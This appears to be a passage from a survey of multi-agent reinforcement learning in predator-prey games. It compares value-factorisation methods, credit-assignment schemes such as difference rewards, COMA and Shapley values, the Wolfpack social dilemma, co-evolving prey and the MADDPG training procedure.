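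*PAC* (Zhou, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022) shows a limit of this approach with a two-state game. Agent 1 must play its first action in one state and its second in the other, but it observes the same thing in both, so it ranks its actions the same way in both. Weighting that improves the fit in one state therefore worsens it in the other. The paper's method, also called PAC, gives each agent's value function extra information during training about which joint action looks best.

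### Results on the grid

Böhmer and colleagues ran each setting eight times. DCG reached the best return throughout. VDN matched it with no penalty, but as the penalty grew, VDN succeeded in only some runs, and at p = −1.5 it failed completely. We would expect roughly this pattern from the two-predator example, since the window for learning shrinks steadily as p falls.

At p = −2, independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX earned a return of 0. QTRAN learned the task but needed more samples than DCG. A coordination graph without shared networks and a method that directly approximated the value of all eight agents' joint action both learned very slowly. Both could represent the payoff but had too much to learn from the available experience.

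Success also depended on which pairs of predators had a payoff. All runs succeeded when every pair had one. Böhmer and colleagues also linked the predators in a ring, in a line, or all to one central predator. Some of those runs found near-optimal policies and others returned 0. They suggest that in the failed runs, the early joint catches may have been between predators that shared no payoff, after which the team stopped trying. A line links 7 of the 28 pairs, so if all pairs are equally likely to meet, three in four early catches would be between unlinked predators and provide no information about pair payoffs.

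Average returns can therefore be misleading. A mean of 20 across eight runs can come from four teams that hunt almost perfectly and four that never hunt.

In the coin-toss version of the game, a predator can catch prey alone, so relative overgeneralisation plays no part. DCG still came close to the best possible return, because one predator could watch the marker that shows the toss and send messages to guide the others. Independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN had much lower returns, since their predators had to herd prey towards the marker to catch them safely. Part of DCG's advantage over these methods may therefore come from communicating during play rather than from overcoming relative overgeneralisation, and the penalty game alone can't separate these two effects.

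Later studies ran the same eight predators and eight prey at p = −2:

- In *PAC*, only PAC and weighted QMIX learned a usable policy.
- Shi, Liu and Peng (2022), in *CURO*, found that weighted QMIX solved the task and that QMIX and QPLEX did not.
- Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *ConcaveQ*, tested penalties from 0 to 2. Only weighted QMIX and their own method, which mixes individual values with a concave function instead of a monotonic one, kept high returns. PAC failed.

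The results for PAC contradict each other, although two of its three authors also worked on ConcaveQ. The ConcaveQ comparison used three runs per method, which is too few to reliably show how often a method works on a task where a run tends to succeed or fail outright. Weighted QMIX is the only method that passed in all three studies.

QPLEX fails even though it can represent the payoff. It starts from the value of the joint action that the agents currently prefer and subtracts an amount, which may depend on the whole joint action, for every deviation. It can therefore fit any payoff in which the agents' individually preferred actions form the best joint action. But if both predators currently prefer to wait, QPLEX cannot assign any joint action a higher value than waiting, including the joint catch, which is worth 10.

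Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agents' policies directly, have the same difficulty. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained such learners on a similar grid in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. The prey avoided predators, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and a capture needed at least two predators next to the prey. Decentralised agents learned more slowly as the penalty grew and ended below the best return. A policy that received all agents' observations earned a positive return only when there was no penalty, so sharing all the information was not enough by itself. Their own method, which learns how much attention each agent should give to each of the others, reached the best return at every penalty. It gave more weight to distant teammates as the penalty grew.

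### Starting with a smaller penalty

Shi and colleagues left QMIX as it was and changed the order of training. Their method, CURO, is a curriculum, a sequence of tasks leading up to the hard one. It first trains a team on a version of the game with little or no penalty, then moves the team to the real game with its learned value function and stored experience. If the team still fails, CURO trains it on a version with a somewhat larger penalty than before and tries the real game again.

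The stored experience turned out to be critical. Without it, the many failed attempts at the start of the new task lower the estimated value of catching before the predators can collect successes. The old records contain many joint catches, and new records replace them only gradually.

With the curriculum, QMIX solved the standard game at p = −2, even though its mixing network was unchanged and still could not represent the payoff. This suggests that QMIX usually fails because its predators do not learn to catch together in the first place, since it can keep a good policy once they have.

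Shi and colleagues then tested a harder version, with 16 predators and 16 prey on a 16-by-16 grid. Three predators had to catch at the same time, and the penalty stayed at 2. If every failed attempt incurs the penalty, extending the two-predator calculation to three shows that a predator should catch only if each partner does so with probability above 0.29. A partner acting at random does so with probability 1/6, or 1/5 if it has five actions available, so catching never looks worthwhile during training. Weighted QMIX, QPLEX and plain QMIX learned nothing useful, while QMIX with the curriculum solved the task on average over five runs.

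They did not test DCG on this version. DCG sums payoffs for pairs of agents, so it can't exactly reproduce a reward that depends on three agents at once, although it might still rank the joint catch first.

The curriculum works only if the designer can lower the penalty, which is easy in a simulated game but harder when the penalty is damage to a robot.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed the monotonicity constraint from QMIX, so the mixing network could have negative weights. An agent's highest-valued action then need not be part of the best joint action. They prove that, under certain conditions, training still leads to values for which it is, provided the agents mostly choose the actions they currently value most. This happens because solutions that fit every payoff exactly but give the wrong action the highest value are unstable,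 so training moves away from them.

Hu and colleagues tested this on a one-step game with a reward of 12 if both agents choose the first of three actions, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX gave the best joint action a value of −12, while the unconstrained version got all nine payoffs right. The proof covers only games with a single state and assumes the network has already fitted all the payoffs, which is the hard part when joint catches are rare. They did not run the method on a pursuit game.

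Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the catch grid with penalties of 0, 2 and 5. They observe that training can settle on any joint action for which, once the agents prefer it, the next fit makes them prefer it again. Existing methods often have several of these stable points, or fail to make the best joint action one of them.

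Multi-round value factorisation lets the team choose several times before it moves. In the first round, it fits a monotonic mixture as usual and records the value of the joint action the agents pick. In the next round, it subtracts that value from every payoff and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose the predators first choose to wait, which is worth 0. In the second round, the joint catch is still worth 10, but the lone attempts, previously worth −5 each, are now worth 0. The game no longer has a penalty, so a monotonic mixture can represent it.

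At a penalty of 5, this method performed best, and the earlier ones mostly ended near 0. Weighted QMIX did adequately only under moderate penalties, and ResQ, another recent method, fluctuated a lot. In the two-predator example, a penalty of 5 means that catching never looks worthwhile next to a partner that acts at random, which helps explain why 5 is so much harder than 2.

The comparison isn't quite even, because this method has two requirements that QMIX doesn't. Each predator needs to know what the whole team chose in the previous round, and the team has to compare joint values during play to decide when to stop.

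Tao and colleagues also ran one-step games with five agents and eight actions each, where only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions have a positive reward. Their method beat the others but no longer reliably found the best joint action, because the agents rarely came across a reward. Clipping the penalties doesn't solve this problem, which is simply too little exploration.

### Does solving this task predict success elsewhere?

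Most of these papers also report results on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit. Methods rank quite differently there. Böhmer and colleagues found that DCG and VDN did about equally well on almost all the battles they tried, although on the catch grid DCG solves the task and VDN gets a return of 0. They concluded that the challenge very probably does not involve relative overgeneralisation. Tao and colleagues' explanation is that one unit's action in a single step has little effect on the outcome of a battle, so a single mistake does little harm and monotonic methods work well.

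The table shows their count of battles in which each method was the best or the worst, with near-ties counted for both:

| Method | On the catch grid with a penalty | Battles where best | Battles where worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-round factorisation | Best | 6 | 0 |
| QMIX | Returns about 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted QMIX | Learns at moderate penalties | 1 | 2 |
| QTRAN | Learned slowly in the runs by Böhmer and colleagues | 1 | 5 |

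Weighted QMIX, the most reliable of the older methods on the catch grid, did worse than QMIX here. Hu and colleagues saw something similar with QTRAN, which found the right action in their one-step games but performed poorly in StarCraft and a football simulator.

DCG did badly in StarCraft until Böhmer and colleagues compressed its payoffs. Units there have up to 13 actions on comparable maps, so each pair has 169 payoffs instead of 36. In the comparison by Li, Gupta and colleagues, DCG won 85 per cent of battles on one map and 55 per cent on another, while QMIX won 95 and 60 per cent. DCG did better than QMIX on a third map, though both rarely won.

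Some methods do well on both tests, including PAC, ConcaveQ and multi-round factorisation. But these results were published by the methods' inventors, who developed them with both tests in mind. A method that solves the catch grid with a large penalty can make agents commit together when acting alone would lower their reward. This helps on another task only if agents face the same kind of situation there.

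Some pursuit games penalize hunting alone even though they have no "catch" action. In the tag game used in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three predators chase one prey on a plane with two obstacles. The predators earn a reward when several of them touch the prey at the same time and otherwise lose reward. The prey gains 1 when exactly one predator touches it and loses 1 when more than one does. The payoffs have the same structure as in the grid game with a catch action, but the predators can always see the prey and each other, so one that arrives early can keep its distance until a partner is close.

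## Dividing the reward for a capture

On the catch grid, when two predators catch a prey, every predator receives the same reward of 10, even one at the far end of the board that did nothing to help. Each predator therefore has to work out whether its own moves mattered, a problem called credit assignment. Designers can leave this problem to a learning method such as VDN or QMIX, which split the team's value into individual values, or they can give the predators different rewards.

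Credit assignment has an older meaning in research on single learners, where it concerns credit over time. A capture at step 40 may depend on a turn the predator made at step 25, and the learner has to find out which of its earlier moves deserve credit. The order of events helps because, as *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, an action can affect only what comes after it and so should get no credit for earlier rewards. This order doesn't help divide credit between agents, because all the predators moved at every step and any of them might have made the difference.

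A chase combines the two problems. A predator may drive the prey towards two teammates, then chase another prey and be far away when the capture happens. That predator gets nothing if rewards depend only on the moment of capture.

### Four ways to pay

Suppose predator 1 lands on a prey while predator 2 stands beside the prey, blocking its escape, and predator 3 is far away. The reward for the capture is 10.

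| Scheme | Predator 1 | Predator 2 | Predator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Captor only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal split among those near the prey | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Distance-based shaping | Paid for each step closer | Paid for each step closer | Paid for each step closer |

A shared reward gives each predator the right goal, since anything that helps the team also raises its own reward. It also rewards idle members. If predator 3 was wandering around a corner while its teammates made a capture, its estimate of the value of wandering there goes up. Such errors average out slowly. Suppose a good move by one predator adds 1 to the team's reward on average, while differences in how its teammates do make the total vary with a standard deviation of 5. To estimate the move's effect with a standard error of 0.5, the predator has to try the move and the alternative about 200 times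 each. With twice as many equally erratic teammates, it needs twice as many tries.

Rewarding only the captor removes this noise but changes each predator's goal. Predator 2 gets nothing for blocking, so it does better to race predator 1 for the prey. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compares how often teams caught the evader when pursuers learned from the sum of all the pursuers' rewards and when they learned only from their own captures. Teams that learned from the sum kept up their success rate even at half the evader's speed. With individual rewards, success fell quickly once the pursuers were no faster than the evader, where a straight chase stops working. Those pursuers did no better than greedy ones. The experiment compares only these two extremes, so it doesn't show whether rewarding the blockers as well as the captor would have been enough to keep up the success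 rate.

An equal split among the predators near the prey rewards the blocker, but its effect depends on how many predators a capture needs. If it takes two, a predator loses nothing by sharing with one partner, because it would earn 0 alone. If one is enough, a partner halves its reward for each capture. Suppose a capture is worth 10, and a predator catches the prey 60 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with help. Help raises the team's expected reward from 6 to 9 but lowers the first predator's from 6 to 4.5. The first predator gains from a partner only if the partner more than doubles the chance of a capture. The partner has a reason to join captures that would have succeeded anyway, since it earns 5 by standing near the prey.

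Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note in *Shapley Q-value* that splitting a reward equally among the whole team amounts to a shared reward, because dividing everyone's reward by the same number doesn't change which policy is best. In PettingZoo's Pursuit, for example, four pursuers that surround an evader earn 5 each, or 20 together. Averaging this over all eight pursuers would give each one 2.5, however far it was from the evader.

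### Paying for progress

Distance-based shaping rewards a predator for getting closer to its prey, so that it learns something long before its first capture. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this for a single learner without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a score, and the extra reward for each move is the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one. A learner that walks back and forth gains nothing, because the extra rewards cancel.

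In a team, a predator's closeness to the prey is a poor measure of how much it helps. A predator may have to move away from the prey at first to get round it and block its escape, and shaping penalizes that move unless the score accounts for the positions of its teammates. Shaping can therefore encourage the greedy behaviour that let the straight-running prey escape in the experiments by Haynes and Sen.

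Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combine shaping with an equal split. They put 20 predators, 10 prey and 10 obstacles on an 8-by-8 grid, where a predator catches a prey by landing on its square. Each predator's reward at each step is

−1 + (1 ÷ number of captors, if it caught a prey) + 0.5 × (old distance to the nearest prey − new distance)

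One predator can capture prey alone, so a partner on the same square cuts its reward from 1 to 0.5. The time penalty probably matters more. If the penalty stops when the last prey is caught, ending the hunt one step sooner spares the predators a total penalty of 20, while all ten captures together give a reward of 10.

The shaping term can penalize a predator for a teammate's capture. For example, a predator may be one square from its nearest prey when a teammate catches that prey, leaving the next one four squares away. If caught prey no longer count, the predator's distance to the nearest prey jumps from 1 to 4, and the formula gives it a penalty of 1.5, which is larger than the reward from the capture. The predator can recover this later by walking to the next prey.

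The predators in this study learn from preferences between pairs of short trajectories and never receive the reward itself. The preferences depend on the summed rewards of a predator and its neighbours in a communication network. The network is a chain from predator 1 to predator 20, and in the main experiment each predator's comparisons cover only itself and the one or two next to it. A predator therefore loses nothing by splitting a capture with a neighbour in the chain, but loses half the reward by splitting it with any other predator. Dai and colleagues found that performance improved when the comparisons covered more of the chain.

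Small rewards for touching an evader can also add up to more than the rewards for captures. Pursuit's default of 0.01 per touch, which *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) kept, is too small for this to happen. If a designer raised it to 1, eight pursuers that each followed an evader for 500 steps would earn 4,000 in touch rewards without catching anything, while catching all 30 evaders would earn at most 600. The total reward would then be a poor measure of how well a team hunts, so counting captures is safer. Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, reported how many evaders their trained Pursuit teams caught.

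### What the team would lose without one predator

A difference reward pays each predator the amount by which its presence or action changed the team's reward:

Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

Here G is the team's reward. The second term doesn't depend on what predator i does, so any change in its behaviour that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount, and the predator's interest matches the team's. The subtraction also largely cancels the effects of the teammates' own choices, which removes most of the noise in the shared reward.

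In one example, a capture is worth 10 and needs predators 1 and 2, while predator 3 is far away. If either of the first two were missing, the team would get 0, so each receives 10. Predator 3 receives 0. The rewards add up to 20, twice the value of the capture, but this does no harm because they serve only as a signal for learning.

Suppose all three predators are beside the prey and any two of them are enough. If one were missing, the other two would still make the capture, so all three receive 0. This is correct as advice to a single predator, since any one of them could leave for another prey without losing the capture, though it looks unfair to a team that has just caught something. Once one has left, the other two each receive 10 for staying. But if two leave at the same step, the remaining predator cannot make the capture alone.

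Computing a predator's difference reward requires knowing what the reward would have been without that predator. A simulator can remove the predator and recalculate the reward. When that isn't possible, designers often replace the predator's action with a default, such as standing still, and the result depends on the default they choose. For example, if predator 2 holds its square while predator 1 steps into the last gap, replacing predator 2's action with standing still changes nothing, so its difference reward is 0 even though the capture depended on it.

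*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) avoids the need for a default action by using a variant called aristocrat utility. It takes the team's reward and subtracts the average reward over all the actions the predator might have taken, weighted by their probability under its current policy. Suppose a capture is worth 10 and fails unless predator 2 holds its square, which it does 90 per cent of the time. The average is 9, so predator 2 receives 1 for holding and −9 for leaving. If predator 1 steps into the gap only half the time, it receives 5 for doing so. The more reliable predator gets less credit for the same capture because each predator's action is compared with its own usual behaviour.

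COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, applies the same subtraction to long-term values:

Aᵢ = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(b | s) Q(s, **a** with i's action replaced by b)

The sum runs over every action b that agent i could take, and πᵢ is that agent's policy. The subtracted term is called a counterfactual baseline. A central network learns Q during training, and the agents don't need it afterwards.

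Subtracting from the reward is simpler than subtracting from Q, but it misses some of the credit for an action's effect on later rewards. Castellini and colleagues give a proof that their method reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning. This is true of the reward at the current step. For later steps, the proof wrongly treats the subtracted amount as independent of the current action, which affects the states that follow. Suppose the team earns 1 at every step that begins with a predator beside the prey. Once the predator is there, no move it makes changes that step's reward, so its difference reward is 0. The moves that brought it there then earn no credit either. COMA avoids this problem because Q includes later rewards.

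### Averaging over the order of arrival

Lloyd Shapley's solution from 1953 divides the whole reward and leaves nothing over. Imagine that the predators join the hunt one at a time, and each receives whatever its arrival adds. The Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that doesn't include predator i. |C| is the number of predators in C, n is the number in the whole team, and v(C) is the reward C could earn on its own. The first bracket is the fraction of arrival orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

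Three predators can arrive in six orders. If a capture worth 10 requires predators 1 and 2, whichever of them arrives later adds 10. Each is the later of the two in three of the six orders, so each gets 5, its average contribution over all the orders. If any two of the three predators suffice, the second to arrive adds 10. Each predator is second in two of the six orders, so each gets 10/3.

| | Predator 1 | Predator 2 | Predator 3 | Total |
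|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 both needed, 3 far away: difference reward | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 and 2 both needed, 3 far away: Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Any two of the three suffice: difference reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any two of the three suffice: Shapley value | 10/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 | 10 |

The Shapley value is the fairer division, but it can give a predator the wrong incentive. In the second case, suppose predator 3 could leave and have a one-in-five chance of catching another prey alone, also worth 10. The team would gain 2 on average if it left, since the first capture succeeds without it. With difference rewards, predator 3 expects 2 for leaving and 0 for staying, so it leaves. With Shapley values, it stays because its share of the first capture is 10/3, which is more than 2.

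The case with a spare predator counts against part of the theory behind Shapley Q-value. Wang and colleagues argue that if each agent maximises its own Shapley value, the team reaches its best result and no subgroup could do better alone. The claim about subgroups holds for convex games, in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The spare-predator case isn't convex, because a predator adds 10 to a lone partner and nothing to a pair. Predators 1 and 2 could earn 10 by themselves but together receive only 6.67. No division of the 10 would satisfy all three pairs, since that would take 15. The paper defines a convex game only as one in which separate groups earn at least as much together as apart, and the spare-predator case meets that weaker condition.

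The number of groups also doubles with each extra agent. A predator in a team of three could join four different groups of teammates, and in a team of 20 it could join 524,288, so any practical method has to sample the groups.

### Do better credit signals speed up learning?

The same question arises when predators' programs are evolved. In *Evolving a Team* (1995), Haynes, Sen and colleagues wanted each of four predators to have its own program. They treated the whole team as one individual with a single score, so its four programs survived or died together. If they had bred four separate populations and drawn one program from each, they would have had to decide how much of the team's score each program deserved, and a weak program would have prospered if it was grouped with three strong ones. To speed up the search, they designed ways of recombining several members of two teams at once.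 The drawback of treating the team as one individual is that a good program can die out because its teammates are bad. Yong and Miikkulainen later used separate populations with a common score, and their networks still settled into different roles.

Wang and colleagues' Shapley method uses one network per predator to estimate what that predator adds to a sampled group. They tested it on a game in which three predators chased a randomly moving prey on a two-dimensional plane. The team's reward was minus the distance between the prey and the nearest predator, plus 10 when any predator touched the prey, which ended the game. The Shapley method learned fastest and eventually caught the prey in about 25 steps. MADDPG, whose critics see all the agents during training, came next, along with independent learners. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which describes the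 same experiment, places COMA after those two and independent actor-critic learners last by a wide margin.

The independent learners' strong result surprised Wang and colleagues, but the rules help explain it. One predator can catch this prey, which doesn't try to escape, so the task requires little credit assignment. The reward also counts only the nearest predator's distance, so the other two predators have no immediate reason to move.

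Castellini and colleagues tested larger teams, with three, five or eight predators trying to stay close to one randomly moving prey on a 10-by-10 grid. The whole team earned a bonus when the prey was within one square of a predator. They compared six methods over ten runs each. Their own two methods subtract from the reward, one using the true reward function and the other a central network that learned to predict the reward. Both did well at every team size, and the one with the learned reward did nearly as well as the one with the true reward. COMA did worse than independent learners with five and with eight predators.

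Castellini and colleagues argue that a reward is easier to learn than a long-term value, because the reward for a given situation and joint action stays the same throughout training, while the correct Q-value changes every time a policy does. The comparison is somewhat unfair to COMA, though, because they chose the learning rates with three predators and kept them for the larger teams. Part of COMA's collapse may come from learning rates that suited only small teams. On their second task, where agents had to spread out over landmarks, the learned reward also fell short as teams grew, although it still beat COMA.

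*Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that drones trained on the difference reward learned faster and reached better results than drones trained on the shared reward. The gap was larger with four drones than with two, and the four-drone team trained on difference rewards reached a normalised score of 94.75 per cent.

Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, propose a compromise between individual and shared rewards. Their method credits an agent with a teammate's reward only from the first moment when the agent's action could have affected that teammate, directly or through others. If predator 3 needs at least six steps to influence predators 1 and 2, and they catch a prey in two, predator 3's current move gets no credit for the catch, but it does get credit for a reward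 they receive eight steps from now. The method is equivalent to individual rewards if the agents never affect each other, and to a shared reward if they all affect each other immediately. The analysis suggests that when agents rarely interact, the method needs fewer samples than a shared reward by a factor of up to the number of agents.

They tested it on level-based foraging, a grid game where agents collect food and some items take several agents at once. It is not a pursuit game, but it has a similar structure to a joint capture. The scores combine six scenarios and leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs:

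| Learning method | Individual rewards | Shared reward | Rewards limited by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| PPO with a central critic | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Usually nobody knows in advance which agents affect each other, so the method has to estimate it. It trains one network to predict an agent's action from that agent's position, and a second network that is also given what happened to a teammate. If the second network predicts clearly better, the action probably affected the teammate. In foraging, this worked almost as well as a hand-written rule that links agents within two squares of each other. It brought no improvement on SMAClite, a simplified version of the StarCraft battles.

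### Does the learned credit match the real contribution?

Faster learning doesn't establish that a method divides credit correctly. Wang and colleagues checked by asking whether each predator's credit rises as it gets closer to the prey. They took 1,000 random samples and computed the correlation between the credit and the reciprocal of the predator's distance:

| Method | Correlation with closeness |
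|---|---|
| Shapley Q-value | 0.321 |
| COMA | 0.127 |
| Independent actor-critic | 0.051 |
| MADDPG | 0.009 |
| Independent DDPG | 0.006 |

They conclude that their method assigns credit fairly. The correlation between closeness and credit is certainly not due to chance, but it is low. Closeness accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in the credit assigned by the Shapley method, and for under 2 per cent in COMA's.

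Closeness is also only a proxy for contribution. Suppose the predators are 2, 5 and 7 squares from the prey, so the team's reward is −2. Removing the nearest predator would lower the reward to −5, while removing either of the others would leave it at −2. The difference rewards are therefore 3, 0 and 0, while the reciprocals of the distances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.14. If a second predator is also 2 squares away, all three difference rewards are 0, even though the first predator's distance hasn't changed. A method could therefore assign credit perfectly even if that credit correlates only loosely with closeness.

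The training procedure gives another reason for doubt. It adjusts the networks until the predators' credits add up to the team's reward plus the discounted credits at the next step, but many different divisions have the same sum. It also never trains the networks on games with a predator missing. To represent a smaller group, the method replaces the absent predators' actions with zeros but leaves their positions in the input. The procedure never directly compares a predator's credit with what the team would have earned without it.

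With three predators, a direct test in a simulator takes little compute. One can copy the game at some step, remove each possible group in turn, continue play with the trained policies and compute the true values. Castellini and colleagues came closer to this kind of check. They compared their networks' predictions with the true rewards, and COMA's with values estimated from 100 simulated continuations. They used both situations that the trained teams met and situations drawn at random. The random ones matter because counterfactuals often involve actions that the agent almost never takes.

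In the predator-prey game, the reward network's errors stayed low in both sets as the team grew. COMA's network also had a very low error with larger teams, yet its predators played badly. Castellini and colleagues suggest that it had settled on accurate values for a poor set of policies, which can leave a team stuck with those policies. They also added errors to the rewards used in the subtraction. Errors equally likely to be too high or too low mostly cancelled out. Setting some rewards to zero did more damage, though the effect was smaller in predator-prey, where most rewards were already zero.

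### Wolfpack

The predators discussed so far share a goal, and the problem is giving each one a useful signal. In Wolfpack, each agent learns only from its own reward, and the rules determine whether cooperating is in its interest. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game, in which two wolves hunt one prey on a grid. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger for each if both are there. The rationale is that two wolves can better defend the carcass from scavengers.

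Company therefore raises a wolf's pay, the opposite of an equal split. The conflict comes from the time and effort of staying together. Suppose a wolf that hunts alone makes two captures every 20 steps, each worth 1, while two wolves that hunt as a pack make one capture, worth 3 to each. If a pack hunter meets a lone hunter, it tries to stay close, and is near enough to share some of the loner's captures. These are the rewards per 20 steps:

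| Captures the follower is near | Both hunt as a pack | Loner / follower | Both hunt alone | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 each | 2 / 0 | 2 each | Stag hunt |
| 30 per cent | 3 each | 3.2 / 1.8 | 2 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 35 per cent | 3 each | 3.4 / 2.1 | 2 each | Chicken |

Both wolves always do best as a pack if they can rely on each other. In the stag hunt, a wolf has reason to hunt alone only if it fears that its partner will. In the prisoner's dilemma, hunting alone earns more reward whatever the partner does, because the loner gets the bonus for having its partner nearby without spending time staying close to it. In chicken, each wolf would rather be the only one hunting alone, but if its partner hunts alone, it does better to follow.

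Giving both wolves the sum of their rewards would remove the conflict of interest that tempts them to hunt alone in the last two rows. With 30 per cent shared captures, each wolf would receive 6 if both hunted as a pack, 5 if only one did and 4 if neither did, so pack hunting would be better for a wolf whatever its partner did. The wolves would still need to coordinate in the stag hunt, where a mixed pair earns 2 in total and two loners earn 4, so a wolf with a solitary partner should still hunt alone.

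Leibo and colleagues trained two independent deep Q-learners as wolves in episodes of 1,000 steps, and varied the bonus for hunting together and the distance within which a wolf counts as present. Increasing either one raised the average number of wolves present at a capture. The effect of the bonus is more informative, because increasing the distance would raise the count even if the wolves behaved as before. Some wolves cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, and others by finding the prey and waiting beside it until the partner arrived.

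To find out which kind of dilemma the wolves faced, the researchers treated policies trained with a large group bonus and capture radius as cooperators and policies trained with small ones as defectors. They paired the policies in every combination and averaged the rewards. Depending on the settings, the average rewards matched the payoffs of a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or chicken.

A payoff table leaves out how hard each strategy is to learn. Hunting as a pack is harder to learn than hunting alone because a wolf has to take account of where its partner is. Wolves with larger neural networks or a larger store of past experience to learn from hunted alone less often. In a second game, where two players gathered apples and could temporarily knock each other out, players with larger networks knocked each other out more often, because aiming at a rival was harder to learn than gathering.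 Wolves that gave more weight to future rewards hunted alone more often, even though patience might be expected to help them wait for a partner.

Prey that reproduce create another conflict between individual and common interest. *Aquarium* (Kölle, Erpelding and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulated sea where fish multiply if they survive long enough and sharks can starve. A shark that spares a fish bears the hunger itself, but any shark can eat the fish's offspring. The paper describes earlier work by Ritz and colleagues, who found that several learning predators could still learn to hunt sustainably in such a setting. The results depended strongly on the animals' speed and how far they could see.

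## Prey that learn to escape

Most of the prey described so far moved at random or followed a rule the researchers wrote. Such a rule never changes, so the predators face one fixed problem, and a rising score means they are getting better at it. Even the prey that ran in a straight line, which was hard to catch, never adapted to the predators.

Some studies fix the predator's behavior and let the prey learn. *Boids of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) evolved prey against four fixed hunting strategies, with five independent runs for each. The prey's survival rate improved over the generations, but only up to a limit that depended on how the predator hunted. Kölle and colleagues trained a group of fish to avoid a shark, and the fish did better when they all learned through one shared network than when each learned alone.

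If both sides learn, each side's score depends on the other. Suppose the predators touch the prey five times per episode after a day of training, and still five times after a week. Learning seems to have stopped. Matching the old players against the new ones could give a different picture:

| | Prey after a day | Prey after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Predators after a day | 5 | 2 |
| Predators after a week | 9 | 5 |

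Here both sides have improved a great deal and the gains cancel out. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. A rising score is just as easy to misread, because an increase from 5 to 9 could mean that the predators improved or that the prey got worse.

Comparisons between methods have the same problem. Barton and colleagues compared three kinds of predator team in simple tag: one that always headed straight for the prey, one that also kept formation, and one that learned. Their mean rewards were 1.85, 4.29 and 13.70. But the prey learned in all three conditions, so each team faced a prey that had trained against it. A prey that trains for 100,000 episodes against a fixed chasing rule should become good at escaping it, which may account for part of the gap.

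### How MADDPG trains both sides

The learning predators in that comparison used MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for games in which agents may have different or opposing rewards. Each agent i has two neural networks. Its policy μᵢ turns the agent's own observation oᵢ into an action. Its critic Qᵢ estimates the agent's expected return from the observations and actions of all the agents, both predators and prey. Simple tag has four agents, so it needs four policies and four critics.

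Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play, each choosing an action from its own observation, with some random noise added for exploration. A memory stores everyone's observations, actions and rewards.
2. The program draws a batch of stored steps. For each agent it computes a target, y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′), where x′ holds all the agents' next observations and each a′ is the action that agent's policy would choose next.
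3. It adjusts each critic to bring Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) closer to the target.
4. It adjusts each policy. The critic's gradient shows which small change to the agent's action would raise Qᵢ, and the program shifts the policy's weights in that direction.

In symbols, the last step follows the average over the batch of

∇μᵢ(oᵢ) × ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)

where the first gradient is with respect to the policy's weights and the second with respect to agent i's own action. Slowly changing copies of the networks supply the targets, which keeps training steadier. The agents use the critics only during training.

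The extra inputs address the main difficulty of independent learning. Given every agent's action, the probability of the next state no longer depends on the agents' policies, so a change in the prey's behavior does not look like a change in the rules of the game. Some instability remains because the targets include the other agents' next actions, which change as the agents learn. Each agent also has its own critic, so the prey's reward can oppose the predators'. VDN and QMIX do not allow this because they learn a single team value.

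Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG with DDPG, the single-agent method that it extends. A DDPG critic sees only its own agent's observation and action. They then paired predators and prey that had trained with different methods, at simple tag's usual speeds:

| Predators' method | Prey's method | Touches per episode |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 11.0 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 16.1 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 10.3 |
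| DDPG | DDPG | 9.4 |

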